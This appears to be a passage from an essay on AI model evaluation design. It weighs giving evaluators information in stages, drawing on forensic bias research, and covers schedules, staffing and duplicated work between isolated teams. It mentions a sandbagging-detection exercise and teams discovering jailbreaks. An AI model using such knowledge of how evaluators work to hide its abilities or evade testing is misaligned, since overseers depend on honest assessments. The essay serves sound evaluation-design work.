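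There is good evidence of the bias this procedure is meant to prevent. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements after being led to believe either that the suspect had confessed or that he had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies covering 14 forensic disciplines.

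This evidence shows that the wrong information can distort an expert's judgement, which makes staging reasonable, but it doesn't test staging or show how many errors staging prevents. To measure that, researchers would have to compare examiners who received the same information in different orders and count their errors.

Some forensic examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate, and AI evaluators make a similar argument when they ask for training histories. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who used a mathematical model of forensic decisions to show that if irrelevant information makes examiners even slightly more willing to declare a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. This is a strong argument against telling a fingerprint examiner that a suspect has confessed, but a much weaker one against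 telling an AI evaluator how a model was trained. That information is relevant to her task, and for relevant information the question is when to disclose it.

Staging has its own weaknesses. People who have put a verdict on record may be reluctant to change it, so a blind first pass could make them less receptive to what they learn later. Some investigations also gain little from it. A red team looking for a failure that anyone can reproduce might as well know everything from the start. A developer with enough money for several searchers could brief only some of them.

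Disclosure also depends on company staff knowing what they may tell evaluators, which can be disputed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for violating policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

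### Time, staff and repeated work

A blind first pass takes time that evaluators may not have. The UK institute estimates that its quickest automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests that include manual work take one to two weeks to run, and the most thorough can take several weeks. An evaluator with one week of access could complete a blind pass or an informed one, but probably not both. The 20 business days in the EU code would be just enough for two passes of two weeks each.

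Longer tests can delay a release. The model may also change during testing, so that customers get a different version from the one the evaluators tested. The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version. That would leave time for a staged evaluation, but someone would have to show that the two versions behave alike.

Isolated teams can work at the same time, so adding one increases staffing more than it lengthens the schedule. The two main phases of the sandbagging exercise took one evaluation team 240 person-hours, not counting preparation, which is a week and a half of full-time work for a team of four. A second team would need another four people for the same period and its own computing budget.

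Those people may be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts understand both a dangerous field and how to bring out a model's abilities. Suppose only one available person knows both virology and AI testing. If she joins Team A, Team B may write a weak plan for biological risks. She cannot advise both teams once they have begun to explore, because she would carry what she learned from one to the other. But she could brief them beforehand in a joint discussion like the one in Wisconsin.

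Separate teams also repeat each other's work. Both may build the same software, fix the same bug and spend days discovering the same jailbreak. Sharing tools and a list of known weaknesses before the split would avoid most of this, although a fault in a shared tool could then mislead both teams. Later discoveries are harder to share, because if a team finds a bug while reading its results, even a warning about it may hint at what those results were. A coordinator who knows neither team's findings could pass on only a description of the bug.

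The developer also has extra work, because its staff must set up secure access for twice as many people and answer two sets of questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle communication with evaluators, which would save time in an ordinary evaluation. With isolated teams, that person could leak information between them, because a team's questions can reveal what it has found. She would have to answer each team separately and in writing, so that someone could later check for leaks.
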